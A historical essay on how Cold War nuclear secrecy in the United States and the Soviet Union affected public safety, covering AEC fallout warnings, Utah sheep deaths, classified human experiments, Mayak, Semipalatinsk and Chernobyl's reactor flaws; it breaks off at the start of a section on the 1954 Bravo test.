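In January 1951 the AEC began testing bombs in Nevada. Snow soon fell on Kodak's headquarters in Rochester, New York, and the company's instruments registered 25 times the normal radiation. The AEC's own safety specialists learned about the fallout from Kodak's complaint. Merril Eisenbud, who ran the AEC's health and safety laboratory in New York, telephoned a contact at the test site. He recalled in Deseret News' *A-Bomb Tests Sent Radiation by Snow Throughout Northeast* (1994) that the man told him he was crazy, because there was no radiation even at the site of the explosion. Eisenbud explained that fission products were still "pretty classified stuff" and that nobody in his group had a working knowledge of them.

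The AEC let Kodak tell the public that the snow was measurably radioactive but could not harm people or animals, according to a *Popular Mechanics* article quoted by Isegoria. In March, Kodak threatened to sue over damage to its products. According to Deseret News' *Film Manufacturers Told of '50s Fallout While Public Was Not*, the AEC then agreed to tell the company in advance about tests and where fallout was likely to land, and extended the service to the rest of the industry.

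Eisenbud described the arrangement in a May 1954 memo, *Cooperation with the Photographic Industry*. His office sent secret and confidential information to a committee of industry technicians with security clearances, and less sensitive material to the manufacturers' association. During the 1953 Nevada tests, the office spoke to the association every day for several days after each explosion and told it the cloud's predicted path and where fallout might come down, either dry or in rain. Kodak put its measurable losses since the beginning of 1951 at $276,701 and was satisfied with the help.

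The service was much worse in the spring of 1954, when the tests were in the Pacific. Warnings usually arrived after contamination had begun. One company had to shut down twice because of radioactive water when the AEC had predicted no significant fallout. Another had heard that the tests would last until the end of June and decided it could not wait that long to start making photographic paper. Contaminated rain followed, and the company had to test the paper and throw out the bad lots. The tests were in fact about to end, and Eisenbud's office sent Webb, who belonged to the cleared committee, a confidential prediction that they would be over by June 1, but he probably read the news in the papers first.

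Senator Tom Harkin, who grew up in rural Iowa, asked in 1997 where the fallout maps for dairy farmers had been. His remarks appear in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Testing at Nevada Test Site, 1950–60* (1998). Film can pick up amounts of radiation too small to hurt anyone, so the Atomic Energy Commission's fallout warning to Kodak does not prove that people nearby were in danger. The commission also had reason to guard its test schedule, which it could share with a few cleared technicians but not with every farmer in Iowa.

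That reason mostly disappeared once a bomb had gone off. By 1953, the AEC was preparing forecasts of where rain might bring down fallout over the next few days. These forecasts contained nothing about the weapon's design, and farmers could have used them to switch cows to stored feed. Kodak had its own radiation detectors and lawyers, so it could show a loss and demand something in return, while most dairy farmers could do neither.

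### The sheep of 1953

In the spring of 1953, while the AEC exploded eleven bombs in Nevada, ranchers in southern Utah were moving their sheep from winter pasture to the area around Cedar City. Two of the explosions, code-named Nancy and Harry, dropped the most fallout where the sheep were grazing. Of the 11,710 sheep in the area, 1,420 pregnant ewes died, along with 2,970 new lambs.

Four veterinarians investigated in June: Arthur Wolff and Monroe Holmes of the US Public Health Service, Robert Veenstra of the Army, and Robert Thompsett, who ran a pet hospital at Los Alamos under contract to the AEC. By then the carcasses were gone, and the veterinarians could examine only a limited number of surviving animals that one rancher had picked out for their symptoms. Wolff, Veenstra and Thompsett named radiation as a likely cause. The AEC immediately classified their reports and did not give them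 to the ranchers or the county authorities, according to the Utah State Archives' *Downwind in Utah*.

The AEC organized further studies, including experiments on sheep at Hanford. On January 6, 1954, it announced that radioactivity had not caused the deaths. The Public Health Service and the federal Bureau of Animal Industry agreed, while Utah's health department reviewed the report without endorsing it. A week later, investigators presented the conclusion to ranchers and the press at a meeting in Cedar City. The ranchers heard the AEC's conclusion but not the three reports that disagreed with it. A veterinarian's opinion about sores on a sheep's face had no use in building a bomb, and it would have helped the ranchers decide whether to hire their own expert.

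The ranchers sued in 1955. Before the trial, their lawyers asked whether anyone involved in the investigation had disagreed with its reports. The government answered that it knew of nobody who "now disagrees". By then, two of the three veterinarians who had suspected radiation had backed away from that view.

Judge A. Sherman Christensen ruled against the ranchers in *Bulloch v. United States* (1956). He held that the AEC had a duty to find out who was in the path of fallout and warn them in time, and that it had given no warning and had not tried to locate the sheep. But he found that radiation had not killed the sheep. Government experts testified that the doses were too low, and the herders, dogs and horses in the same area showed no ill effects. The government blamed cold weather, poor feeding and disease. The ranchers' lawyer alleged a cover-up at the trial, and said yes when Christensen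 asked if he was really supposed to believe that scientists would hide a danger to people as well as sheep.

Congressional hearings in 1979 revealed new documents, and the ranchers returned to court. They alleged that the AEC had concealed experiments in which radiation harmed unborn lambs in similar ways, and had pressed its investigators to change their testimony. In *Bulloch v. United States* (1982), the same judge threw out his earlier judgment and ordered a new trial because government representatives had committed fraud on the court. He did not rule that fallout had killed the sheep.

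That trial never took place. An appeals panel reversed the ruling in 1983, in an opinion by Chief Judge Seth, and the full appeals court reached the same result in 1985. The judges held that the government's conduct was not fraud on the court, which requires corruption of the judicial process itself, not just one side misleading the other. The 1956 judgment stood, and no court ever considered the later evidence in deciding what caused the deaths. In 1990, Congress set up compensation for people harmed by fallout but left out the sheep. The bill's sponsor, Wayne Owens, said Congress simply did not want to deal with the issue, according to Deseret News' *Justice Still Eludes Sheep Ranchers* (1990).

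## Were hazards classified for security or to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits?

Officials seldom wrote down why they classified something, so it is hard to establish why the AEC withheld the veterinarians' reports on the Utah sheep. But in 1947, when the new agency had to decide what to do with wartime reports on experiments on people, officials wrote explicitly about lawsuits and bad publicity in their letters, some of which were secret until the 1990s.

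### Experiments on people

On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood, an Army engineer at the AEC, wrote to H. A. Fidler, who handled declassification at Oak Ridge. He told Fidler to withhold any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" and classify it as Secret (full text in *U.S. AEC document*, 2012). He also asked Fidler to raise three reports up for declassification from a lower level to Secret and check whether copies had left the project. Haywood gave no military reason in the memo. He exempted papers on treating patients with radioactive materials, so doctors could still publish work meant to help them.

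The order was meant to hide experiments, but Fidler's staff at first also applied it to routine checks on plant workers and to accidents in which plutonium had entered someone's body. Other plutonium workers could have learned from those accidents. In May another colonel told Fidler that only deliberate experiments needed to be secret, as ACHRE found in his files.

The classification rules of the time gave Haywood some support. According to ACHRE, they called for protecting the government's "prestige" as well as national security. But information that would merely damage the government belonged at the Confidential level, and Haywood asked for the higher Secret level. Some officials may have believed that hostile public opinion itself threatened national security, in which case they would not have seen two separate motives.

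The most sensitive of the experiments involved plutonium. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the AEC injected eighteen hospital patients with it to learn how much the body kept and how much it excreted. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two patients in Chicago because he saw nothing in it that the declassification guide forbade.

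ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* traces how others overruled him. In February an AEC declassification officer wrote that the report's "coldly scientific manner" would have a very poor effect on the public. The officer thought the doctors had probably obtained consent, but the report did not mention it, and without documents to prove it the AEC faced "a devastating lawsuit". In March the head of the Medical Division agreed with the public relations staff that release would be unwise. He added that nobody outside the AEC could get plutonium for experiments, so outsiders did not need the paper. In July the directors of biology and health at Argonne National Laboratory advised that release would not harm the national interest. One of them had helped write the report and may have wanted it published. The AEC still refused, this time because the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment.

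That refusal matched new rules on human experiments. In April 1947 Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, required some expectation that an experiment would help the patient, and required two doctors to certify in writing that the patient had understood and agreed. The AEC then set similar conditions for declassifying earlier experiments. The seventeen plutonium injections that preceded the rules met neither condition. Doctors could therefore publish only experiments that met the AEC's ethical standard. The rest stayed secret, so the patients with the best grounds for complaint were the least likely to find out what had been done to them.

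In 1950 Wright Langham, a Los Alamos scientist, and doctors in Rochester, New York, wrote a fuller report on the injections. Its measurements became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures. The AEC's head of biology and medicine, Shields Warren, approved it as Confidential, with limited circulation. In 1971, at the urging of the researcher Patricia Durbin, the AEC relabeled it "Official Use Only", which let officials disclose it on request. Until then, the public could not obtain the report, and scientists without access could not check the data behind the safety procedures.

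### Hazards to workers

Fear of lawsuits also affected what the AEC released about its workplaces. Insurance and public relations staff reviewed medical reports before declassification until at least April 1949. Deseret News' *Smoking Gun Targets Radiation Tests* (1994) describes the insurance review as a way to keep back anything that might lead to claims. The reviewers did not always object. In February 1948 the Insurance Branch warned that one report "might arouse some claim consciousness on the part of former employees", but could not say that publication would unjustifiably harm the AEC.

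In September 1947 Albert Holland, the AEC's acting medical adviser, proposed making all documents about "known medical or public health hazards" Confidential. Under his proposal, medical papers could be unclassified only if they did not deal directly with hazards and would not cause "mass hysteria" or claims against the AEC. Officials would have classified a document for describing a danger, even if it contained nothing about weapons. Holland's list of sensitive subjects included the medical effects of accidental chain reactions, the danger Feynman had explained to Oak Ridge's staff three years earlier.

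In another case, officials tried to suppress a study that found the radiation standards for government employees inadequate. They feared "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees", according to Deseret News. The finding mattered most to those employees, who could have used it to demand better protection or decide to leave.

### Bones and fish

In 1953 the AEC began Project Sunshine, a worldwide study of strontium-90 from fallout. Because strontium collects in bone, the scientists needed human remains, especially from children. The first plan came from Rand, a research organization that advised the Air Force. It called for twelve human samples from each of six places, including Boston, Japan and either Kansas or Iowa.

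The AEC kept its tissue-collection project secret and gave collectors a cover story. *In 1950's U.S. Collected Human Tissue to Monitor Atomic Tests* (1995) reports that some were told the study was about natural radium, and that the AEC took tissue from bodies without the permission of the next of kin. The transcript of a secret meeting in January 1955 shows that AEC officials knew the collection was legally and ethically doubtful. They used the cover story to obtain samples from 20 foreign countries and several states, according to Deseret News' *Skulduggery Used to Collect Human Tissue for Fallout Tests*. The Defense Department similarly called its own collection of milk and urine downwind of bomb tests "nutritional studies".

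J. Laurence Kulp, who led Columbia University's part of Project Sunshine, defended the work in 1995. He said that, as far as he could remember, his group had obtained all its bones legally, from medical school cadavers, morgues and amputations. He saw no moral issue in measuring ash from remains that would have been burned anyway. These arguments do not justify the story that the AEC told collectors.

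The secrecy also kept results from people who might have wanted them. In February 1954 the scientists tested bones from a stillborn baby in Utah and found 36% more strontium-90 than the average for 55 stillborn babies in Chicago. One baby could not show that Utah was more contaminated, but the result was a reason to test more people there. Secrecy made that harder by limiting whom the staff could ask for samples and what they could say.

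ACHRE found that officials expressly considered public relations when they kept the tissue sampling secret. It had more trouble finding a security reason in documents from the time, and surviving participants struggled to reconstruct one in 1995. The AEC began declassifying the project in the mid-1950s, and Kulp and two colleagues published their measurements in *Science* in February 1957. The United States was still testing bombs in the atmosphere, so if the measurements had revealed anything important about weapons in 1954, similar measurements would probably have done so in 1957.

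Willard Libby, a chemist who worked on Project Sunshine and became an AEC commissioner, cited both security and embarrassment in a February 1955 letter to Congress about a planned survey of radioactivity in the Pacific. He said the results would be Restricted Data because they could reveal information about weapons. The survey itself was not Restricted Data, but the AEC had made its purpose Secret anyway. Libby wanted to avoid reviving fears in Japan about radioactive fish, and he thought "unfriendly interests" could embarrass the United States if they learned of bomb debris near Taiwan.

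Both motives also affected what Hanford told people who fished in the Columbia River. In 1954, during a major expansion of the plant, Parker warned that it might be necessary to close parts of the river to public fishing. He and others noted that a closure could substantially damage public relations. According to ACHRE, for that reason and because of the worry about revealing plutonium output, Hanford published no figures and gave no public warning about the fish until many years later.

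Security was a stronger reason to withhold the contamination figures than to withhold a warning. A notice telling people not to eat fish from a stretch of river would have revealed that contamination had passed some limit, but not by how much. Because security and the wish to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits were both reasons to stay silent, Hanford's managers never had to decide whether security alone justified withholding the warning.

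### Who decides what is secret

ACHRE accepted that some secrecy was merited on security grounds, including secrecy about the purpose of the Green Run. It also found that since about 1950 the government had very rarely classified the existence of human radiation research. In May 1955 the AEC's medical advisers reported that less than 5% of its medical program was classified.

That figure counts only formally classified work. Officials could also withhold information without classifying it, which left no classification decision for anyone to challenge. In January 1951 the Air Force's surgeon general circulated conclusions about the effects of radiation on the whole body, writing that they were not classified but "should not be given general publicity". Later that year President Harry Truman limited classification to matters of national security, but his order did not stop this informal practice.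 In April 1953 Argonne told a member of the public, "We do not conduct experiments on human beings", although another part of the AEC was advertising the success of such research.

Decades earlier, the German sociologist Max Weber had argued that officials gain power over parliaments and the public by keeping what they know secret. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he accepted that diplomacy and military work require some secrecy, but thought officials extend it far beyond what their work needs.

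The AEC had a more specific incentive to withhold damaging reports, because it paid for the experiments, faced any lawsuits over them, and decided what potential claimants could read. If officials released such a report, the agency would be blamed at once, whereas the harm from withholding it would fall later and mostly on other people. Outsiders could not judge whether security justified withholding a document without reading it. In internal letters, AEC officials cited publicity and lawsuits as grounds for secrecy, while telling the public that only national security justified it.

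In 1997 a commission on government secrecy chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of regulation that governs what citizens may know, unlike most domestic regulation, which governs what they may do. A factory owner can read a pollution rule, work out what it costs and lobby against it, but the public cannot see how much a secrecy rule covers. The commission wanted Congress to set the principles of classification in law instead of leaving them mainly to presidential orders. Those orders now forbid classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but the ban is hard to enforce unless someone without a stake in the decision can see what officials withheld.

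Nobody can now work out how often each motive led to classification. The Department of Energy found only fragments of the AEC's insurance and declassification branch files, according to ACHRE's *The Records of Our Past*. Officials purged the AEC's Intelligence Division files in the 1970s and as late as 1989. The missing insurance files might show more decisions made to avoid lawsuits, and the purged intelligence files might have contained security reasons that no longer appear anywhere else.

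### Public alarm as a danger

The best argument for the officials is that public alarm could have forced the AEC to stop tests the country needed. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, and many American leaders thought falling behind was more dangerous than fallout. If they were right, stopping the tests would have made the country less safe.

ACHRE found that officials worried both that people would misunderstand the risks and overreact, and that they would understand the risks and still withdraw their support. If officials fear that people will misunderstand a risk, they can explain it instead of hiding it. The AEC tried a limited version of this in 1949, when it published a pamphlet on radioactive waste that contained no numbers, to "dispel and allay possible latent hysteria". But if people would understand a risk and object to it, secrecy denies them a say in whether to accept it.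 ACHRE agreed that officials should withhold information if releasing it might jeopardize the outcome of an intense national crisis. But it warned that officials could also claim that disclosure would endanger a program in order to hide the matters that affect people most and most need public debate.

Officials were right that information about fallout could threaten a program. Public concern helped bring about the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Kulp thought Project Sunshine had provided the treaty's scientific basis. But the treaty also weakens the case for secrecy, because the three governments decided they could do without atmospheric tests and continued testing underground.

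The effort to prevent alarm also put pressure on the AEC's own health experts. Its Division of Biology and Medicine was responsible for studying whether fallout was dangerous. William Neuman, who directed an AEC-funded laboratory in Rochester, recalled in 1973 that the government had also expected the division to win public acceptance for weapons tests. He wrote that this "very nearly tore the Division apart".

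AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes ACHRE's judgment that secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage to individuals, communities and the government than radiation had done physically. The committee could estimate radiation doses but had no comparable way to measure lost trust.

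## How did secrecy affect safety in the Soviet nuclear complex?

The AEC withheld reports partly because it feared lawsuits and bad publicity. Soviet nuclear officials had much less reason to fear either, because the Communist Party controlled the newspapers and the courts. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name concealed its purpose, made the country's nuclear weapons and also designed civilian reactors. Until 1984, the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the same ministry, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), a 1992 report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

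The advisers reprinted the 1991 findings of a Soviet commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg. The commission found that the country had no law on nuclear power, that nobody bore full responsibility for a plant's safety, and that setting up a body of independent experts was very difficult.

Many nuclear workers lived in closed cities, fenced towns that Soviet maps did not show and that outsiders could enter only with permission. Oak Ridge had worked in much the same way during the war, but the Soviet cities stayed secret for decades.

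### Mayak and the Techa River

The Mayak plant in the southern Urals made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949. Moscow then demanded more bombs in less time. Between 1948 and 1958, 17,245 Mayak workers received overdoses of radiation, according to *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012).

From 1949 the plant discharged liquid waste into the Techa, a river that villagers used for drinking and cooking. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*, a study of women who had lived along the river, reports a total of 2.75 million curies, about 95% of it released between March 1950 and November 1951. The Techa received about 4,000 curies a day during those 21 months, so every two days it took in roughly as much radioactivity as Hanford released in the whole Green Run. Curies measure activity, not harm, and the substances were different.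 The Green Run's iodine was short-lived, while about a fifth of the Techa waste was strontium, including long-lived strontium-90.

Several outbreaks of radiation sickness followed in the villages downstream. People there learned by falling ill that the secret plant was dangerous. A spy who heard of an order to draw water only from wells would have learned that the river was contaminated, but not how the plant made plutonium.

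Mayak also began discharging waste into Lake Karachai in the 1950s. The lake dried out in 1967, and the wind spread its contaminated sediment (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*, 2025).

### The explosion of 1957

The plant stored its most radioactive waste in steel tanks inside concrete vaults, with water to carry away the heat of radioactive decay. On September 29, 1957, one of the tanks exploded. Akleyev and colleagues worked from Soviet records released after the Cold War. According to their 2017 paper, quoted in *Soviet nuclear disasters*, the temperature-control system failed and the tank received too little cooling water. Its contents boiled dry, leaving nitrate salts that reached 330 to 350°C and exploded. In the writer James Mahaffey's harsher account, a cooling pipe broke in 1956 and engineers turned off the water because digging up the tank would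 have been too much work.

Neither version shows that secrecy caused the explosion. The people in charge of the tank knew what was in it and had instruments to measure its temperature. An outside inspector might have asked why a tank of hot waste had no working cooling, but Mayak had no outside inspectors.

The tank held about 20 million curies. Akleyev and colleagues found that about 90% of this landed within five kilometers. The wind carried the other 2 million curies northeast over an area where, by Rabl's figures, 270,000 people lived.

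Residents saw bluish-violet colors in the sky that evening, and the regional press suggested they were polar lights. Within days, officials were ordering peasants to slaughter their animals, bury their crops and plow up their fields. Officials eventually emptied and demolished more than 20 villages, with over 11,000 inhabitants, without explaining why. Most people could guess that something had gone badly wrong at Mayak, but families who were allowed to stay could not tell from that whether their wells or milk were safe.

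Bellona (2017), an environmental group, reports that the authorities gave women and children rags and mops to clean up, without protective gear, and told them that a coal boiler had exploded in the nearby town of Kyshtym. The Army could have used its Trinity cover story to move people out of danger, but the boiler story made the cleaners less safe, because people who thought they were wiping up soot would not worry about carrying it home to their children.

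The explosion's death toll is disputed. According to early rumors in the West, it killed hundreds and injured thousands. Akleyev and colleagues attributed 27 of 1,426 solid cancers in the exposed population to the accident, or 1.9%, though the share was above 17% in the most heavily exposed groups. Over thirty years, deaths from leukemia were no more common than among unexposed people. These figures estimate cancer cases, not all deaths, and they describe a population from which officials had removed many of the people in the worst places. They still make hundreds of cancer deaths in that population unlikely. Bellona gives much more alarming figures for the Techa villages, including birth defects at 25 times the national rate, but attributes them to residents and cites no study.

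Researchers can make such estimates because Soviet doctors had been collecting data on these populations since the early 1950s. Rühm and colleagues report that the contamination became public as the Cold War ended, and that Russian scientists published their first collected results in an English-language journal in 1994. Joint American and Russian studies later covered about 30,000 Mayak workers and more than 60,000 other people. The American government ended its support after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. International radiation standards are now based partly on this work, but the villagers needed the measurements while they were still drinking from the river.

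### The dispensary at Semipalatinsk

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear explosions at its Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, 111 of them in the atmosphere, according to *Studies of Health Effects from Nuclear Testing* (Grosche, Zhunussova et al., 2015). Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the bomb program, had declared the area uninhabited.

Staff at the Semipalatinsk test site predicted where fallout would land and sometimes moved people out of its way. In 1953 they evacuated the village of Sarzhal and brought its residents back 19 days later. They paid less attention to people's health. *Population Health in Regions Adjacent to the Semipalatinsk Nuclear Test Site* (1998), by Logachev, Mikhalikhina and colleagues, reports that after the first test, in 1949, doctors examined ten inhabitants of one settlement, and did so only once.

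Systematic examinations began in 1956, when the Soviet health ministry ordered a clinic for the city of Semipalatinsk. The authorities named it Anti-Brucellosis Dispensary No. 4, after an infection that people catch from farm animals. History Today's *Kazakhstan’s Nuclear Nightmare* describes its actual purpose as research on the effects of radiation. The staff examined people who came for treatment but never told them exactly what was wrong, according to Fairewinds' *The Nuclear Sins of the Soviet Union Live on in Kazakhstan*. Patients who believed the name might have avoided sick sheep without knowing that fallout on the pasture was the danger.

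It is still unclear how much illness the doctors saw. Logachev and colleagues, Russian scientists, found that people near the site were in poor health but that no survey had detected any cases of radiation sickness. Futurism's *Chernobyl's Legacy* reports that military doctors found three acute cases in the city of Ust-Kamenogorsk after a test in August 1956. The dispensary's files might have settled the matter, but in 1991 a committee from Moscow opened the building, destroyed some records and took others away.

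Scientists from Kazakhstan's academy investigated separately from 1957 to 1960. They described a condition of bleeding, hair loss, fainting and fatigue, which they named after the village of Kainar, and concluded that the tests were harming people. Atchabarov's *Kainar Syndrome* (2015) recounts that the authorities did not believe them and that some of the results went unpublished. Logachev and colleagues object that the Kazakh team blamed radiation for illnesses that bad food and poor sanitation could explain. But by Atchabarov's account, the Kazakh team identified lack of vitamin C as a risk factor alongside radiation. The two sides could have debated this in journals if both had been free to publish.

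Instead, the authorities put Dispensary No. 4 in charge of monitoring. They had a practical reason, since the separate expeditions had duplicated work and used methods that nobody could compare. But the decision also made a secret clinic the main judge of whether the tests were hurting anyone.

Researchers used surviving records from 1960 to 1991 to assemble a group of about 20,000 people, half from exposed villages and half from elsewhere. A wider register covers more than 100,000. Grosche and colleagues report that the doses had no detectable effect on deaths from heart disease, while thyroid lumps became more common as doses rose. Early estimates of cancer deaths had to be revised because the first method of reconstructing doses gave figures that were too high.

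*Thyroid doses estimated for a cohort of people exposed to fallout* (Drozdovitch, Lipikhina and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs doses for 3,183 people, most of whom were children or teenagers when the tests began. The average thyroid dose was 0.43 gray (the standard unit for the energy that radiation deposits in tissue), of which 0.34 came from food, mainly fresh milk from cows and mares. People could have avoided about four-fifths of the average dose by switching to stored food for some weeks after each test. Soviet officials may not have known this at first, since Hanford's scientists did not understand the danger of milk in 1949. The test site had measured radiation in only 35 of the 146 settlements where these people lived, so the researchers had to work around gaps that no later study can fill.

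### Faults in a civilian reactor

The weapons ministry's habits carried over into electricity generation. Its institutes designed the RBMK, a large reactor that used graphite to slow neutrons and boiling water to carry away heat. The first started up near Leningrad in 1973, and a separate Ministry of Power later ran others at Chernobyl in Ukraine.

The design had two serious faults. Water absorbs some neutrons, so when more of it turned to steam, more neutrons were left to split uranium. Under some conditions this raised the power, which boiled more water and raised the power again. The designers had calculated that a reactor would shut itself down if it lost all its water, but later calculations showed that the reaction would speed up out of control.

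The other fault was in the control rods. Operators lowered these neutron-absorbing rods into the core to slow the reaction and raised them to speed it up. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part, and when the rod was fully raised, 1.25 meters of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there briefly sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Under some conditions, pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore make the reactor's power surge.

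Insiders had warnings of both faults. On November 30, 1975, an accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant damaged the reactor and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. A commission set up by the weapons ministry understood that the reactor's design was the cause, and in 1976 it recommended urgent work on whether the emergency shutdown was adequate. Nobody carried out the recommendations or told the operators of other RBMK plants the real cause, and Chernobyl's operators remained unaware of it.

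In late 1983 physicists detected the fault in the rods while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl, the reactor that later exploded. That December the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the science behind the RBMK, warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. In February 1984 the design institute told all RBMK plants that it intended to let operators fully raise no more than 150 of the 211 rods, but the operating instructions never included this limit. Many specialists thought the dangerous conditions would never occur, and the IAEA's advisers concluded that people had apparently forgotten the matter.

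The instructions did contain a rule that might have helped, which required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. The operators believed that this was for spreading power evenly, but it also determined whether the emergency shutdown worked. Like the Oak Ridge chemists before Feynman's visit, they did not know which quantity was critical to their safety. Calculations after the accident showed that with about 30 rods' worth in the core, the shutdown cut the reaction strongly, but with only 7 it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. The operators' desk had no display of the rod equivalent, and a computer 50 meters away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

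On April 26, 1986, staff at Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. They had raised nearly all the control rods, leaving far fewer than the required minimum of 15 in the core. An engineer pressed the emergency button, the power surged, and the reactor was destroyed within seconds. The IAEA's advisers think the rods were probably decisive, though they could not be certain what started the surge.

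### From operators to designers

When Soviet delegates explained the accident in Vienna that August, they blamed an extremely improbable series of violations by the operators. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that the delegates also admitted some design flaws, including the effect of steam. They did not mention the rods, although reports to the government's commission of inquiry had identified several defects by early June. The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet account plausible and based their first report, INSAG-1, on it. Soviet experts acknowledged the fault in the rods only in 1987, after Western analysts had worked out that something else must have added to the surge.

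INSAG-7 revised the verdict in 1992. Several of the alleged violations had broken no rule:

| Alleged violation | What the IAEA's advisers concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Switching off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could approve this, and did; it did not affect the accident |
| Disabling the shutdown triggered by loss of both turbines | Normal procedure at low power |
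| Keeping too few rods in the core | A real violation, but the operators did not know why it was so dangerous |

The advisers still faulted the operators. They called critical actions "most ill judged", especially the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was already in an unplanned state. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge that night, thought they were still too hard on the staff. They had criticized the operators for running the reactor with its cooling water so close to boiling, but he replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the regulations allowed this and that the reactor could not avoid it. He thought the designers should have built a reactor that met its own standards instead of explaining its deadly risks to operators.

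Secrecy was only part of the problem. INSAG-7 puts more weight on poor communication, weak analysis and pressure to produce electricity. Shteynberg's commission also blamed outdated computers, which could not model the reactor properly until shortly before the accident. The design institute had written to the plants about the rods, but the letter was vague, and because officials had concealed the cause of the Leningrad accident, the operators lacked the best reason to treat it as urgent.

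The regulator was badly placed to notice when a reactor design departed from the safety standards. Soviet rules required designers to list every departure and get it approved. Chernobyl's designers listed none, and in 1975 the supervisory committee inside their own ministry approved their safety report anyway. The Kurchatov scientist A. K. Kalugin later wrote that years of running military reactors without accidents had led people to believe that correct instructions alone guaranteed safety. Outside engineers might have challenged that belief if they had been allowed to see the design.

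### What American institutions changed

Both governments watched people secretly and used similar disguises. Herde pretended to be an agriculture official while he measured iodine in cattle near Hanford, and the Semipalatinsk doctors pretended to study a cattle disease. The CIA had a clear picture of the Soviet Union's Kyshtym explosion by 1960 but told the public nothing. Rabl attributes this silence to a wish to protect the nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford.

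American residents also waited decades to learn what nearby plants had released. Hanford's wartime iodine releases became public after about forty years, as did Mayak's discharges into the Techa. Hanford's staff had sharply cut its emissions by 1949, the year Mayak's discharges into the river began, without any pressure from the public.

Americans outside the nuclear complex could do more than their Soviet counterparts once they suspected a problem. Utah's ranchers lost their lawsuit, but it made the government put answers on the record that others could later check. Congress held hearings, though it didn't compensate people harmed by fallout until 1990. Activists requested Hanford's documents and got them. Columbia University's scientists published their bone measurements in 1957, while some of the Kazakh academy's findings from the same period stayed unpublished.

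Congress also broke up the AEC, and from 1975 a separate commission regulated civilian reactors, though American weapons plants continued to supervise themselves. The Soviet safety committee left the weapons ministry nine years later. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American plants made far-reaching changes to operator training and accident procedures. Edward Frederick, an operator who had made mistakes that day, later told an international conference that operators should never be put in a situation that engineers had not analyzed.

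But openness had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to send operators clear instructions, but it had sent none by the time the staff at Three Mile Island made the same mistake eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident. State secrecy had not kept the company from sending them, so a Soviet Union without secrecy might also have failed to act on what it learned at Leningrad and Ignalina.

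Russians who live near Mayak have been able to go to court since the Soviet Union collapsed, but it has not been safe to do so. Nadezhda Kutepova, a lawyer, spent years helping them claim benefits for living in contaminated areas. In 2015 the Justice Ministry declared her legal aid group a foreign agent, state television began suggesting she was a spy, and she fled to Paris, according to Bellona.

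## How did outside scientists work out the fallout from the 1954 Bravo test?

Less than a year after Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1, 1954, outside scientists had worked out much of what the AEC was withholding, whereas people near Hanford and Mayak waited decades to learn what had fallen on them. The scientists could do this because a fishing boat had carried some of the fallout to Japan, where American secrecy rules did not apply.

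### The test at Bikini

The AEC exploded Bravo on a coral reef at Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, shortly before seven in the morning. Its scientists thought the most likely yield was 6 megatons, or the force of 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The fireball sucked up coral, which fell back as dust while still intensely radioactive.

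The planners had also misjudged fallout itself. A hydrogen device tested in 1952 had seemed to leave almost none nearby. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that the device had produced a great deal of fallout, but the wind had blown it over open sea and monitors seem to have taken readings only on islands. Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission 1952-1960* reports that military officers concluded that dangerous fallout beyond Bikini was unlikely. The scientific director, Alvin Graves, had some difficulty persuading them to plan for evacuations. A reviewer who asked where the 1952 fallout had gone might have caught the mistake.

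The government had declared a "danger area" around the test site, mainly to keep foreign observers away. Its eastern border left out the nearest inhabited atolls, Rongelap and Ailinginae, because the Interior Department did not want to move the residents for the whole series of tests. A captain who stayed outside the area had no way of knowing that the danger extended beyond it.

The cloud drifted east over both atolls. On March 2 aircraft evacuated 28 Americans from a weather station on Rongerik, but the Navy did not reach Rongelap until the next morning or Utirik until March 4. It evacuated 236 islanders in all. The 64 on Rongelap had received an estimated 175 rad (for this kind of radiation, a rad is close to a roentgen). They suffered skin lesions, low blood counts and some hair loss, and could not go home until June 1957.

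A marine corporal stationed on Kwajalein, where the Navy took the islanders, wrote to his mother that they had burns. The AEC then announced that it had moved some people during "a routine atomic test" and that "There were no burns." Shapiro (1954), in *Experiment in Annihilation*, a critique pieced together from news reports, found it odd that the AEC described the exposure as unexpected but the evacuation as having gone "according to plans".

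### Ash in a Japanese port

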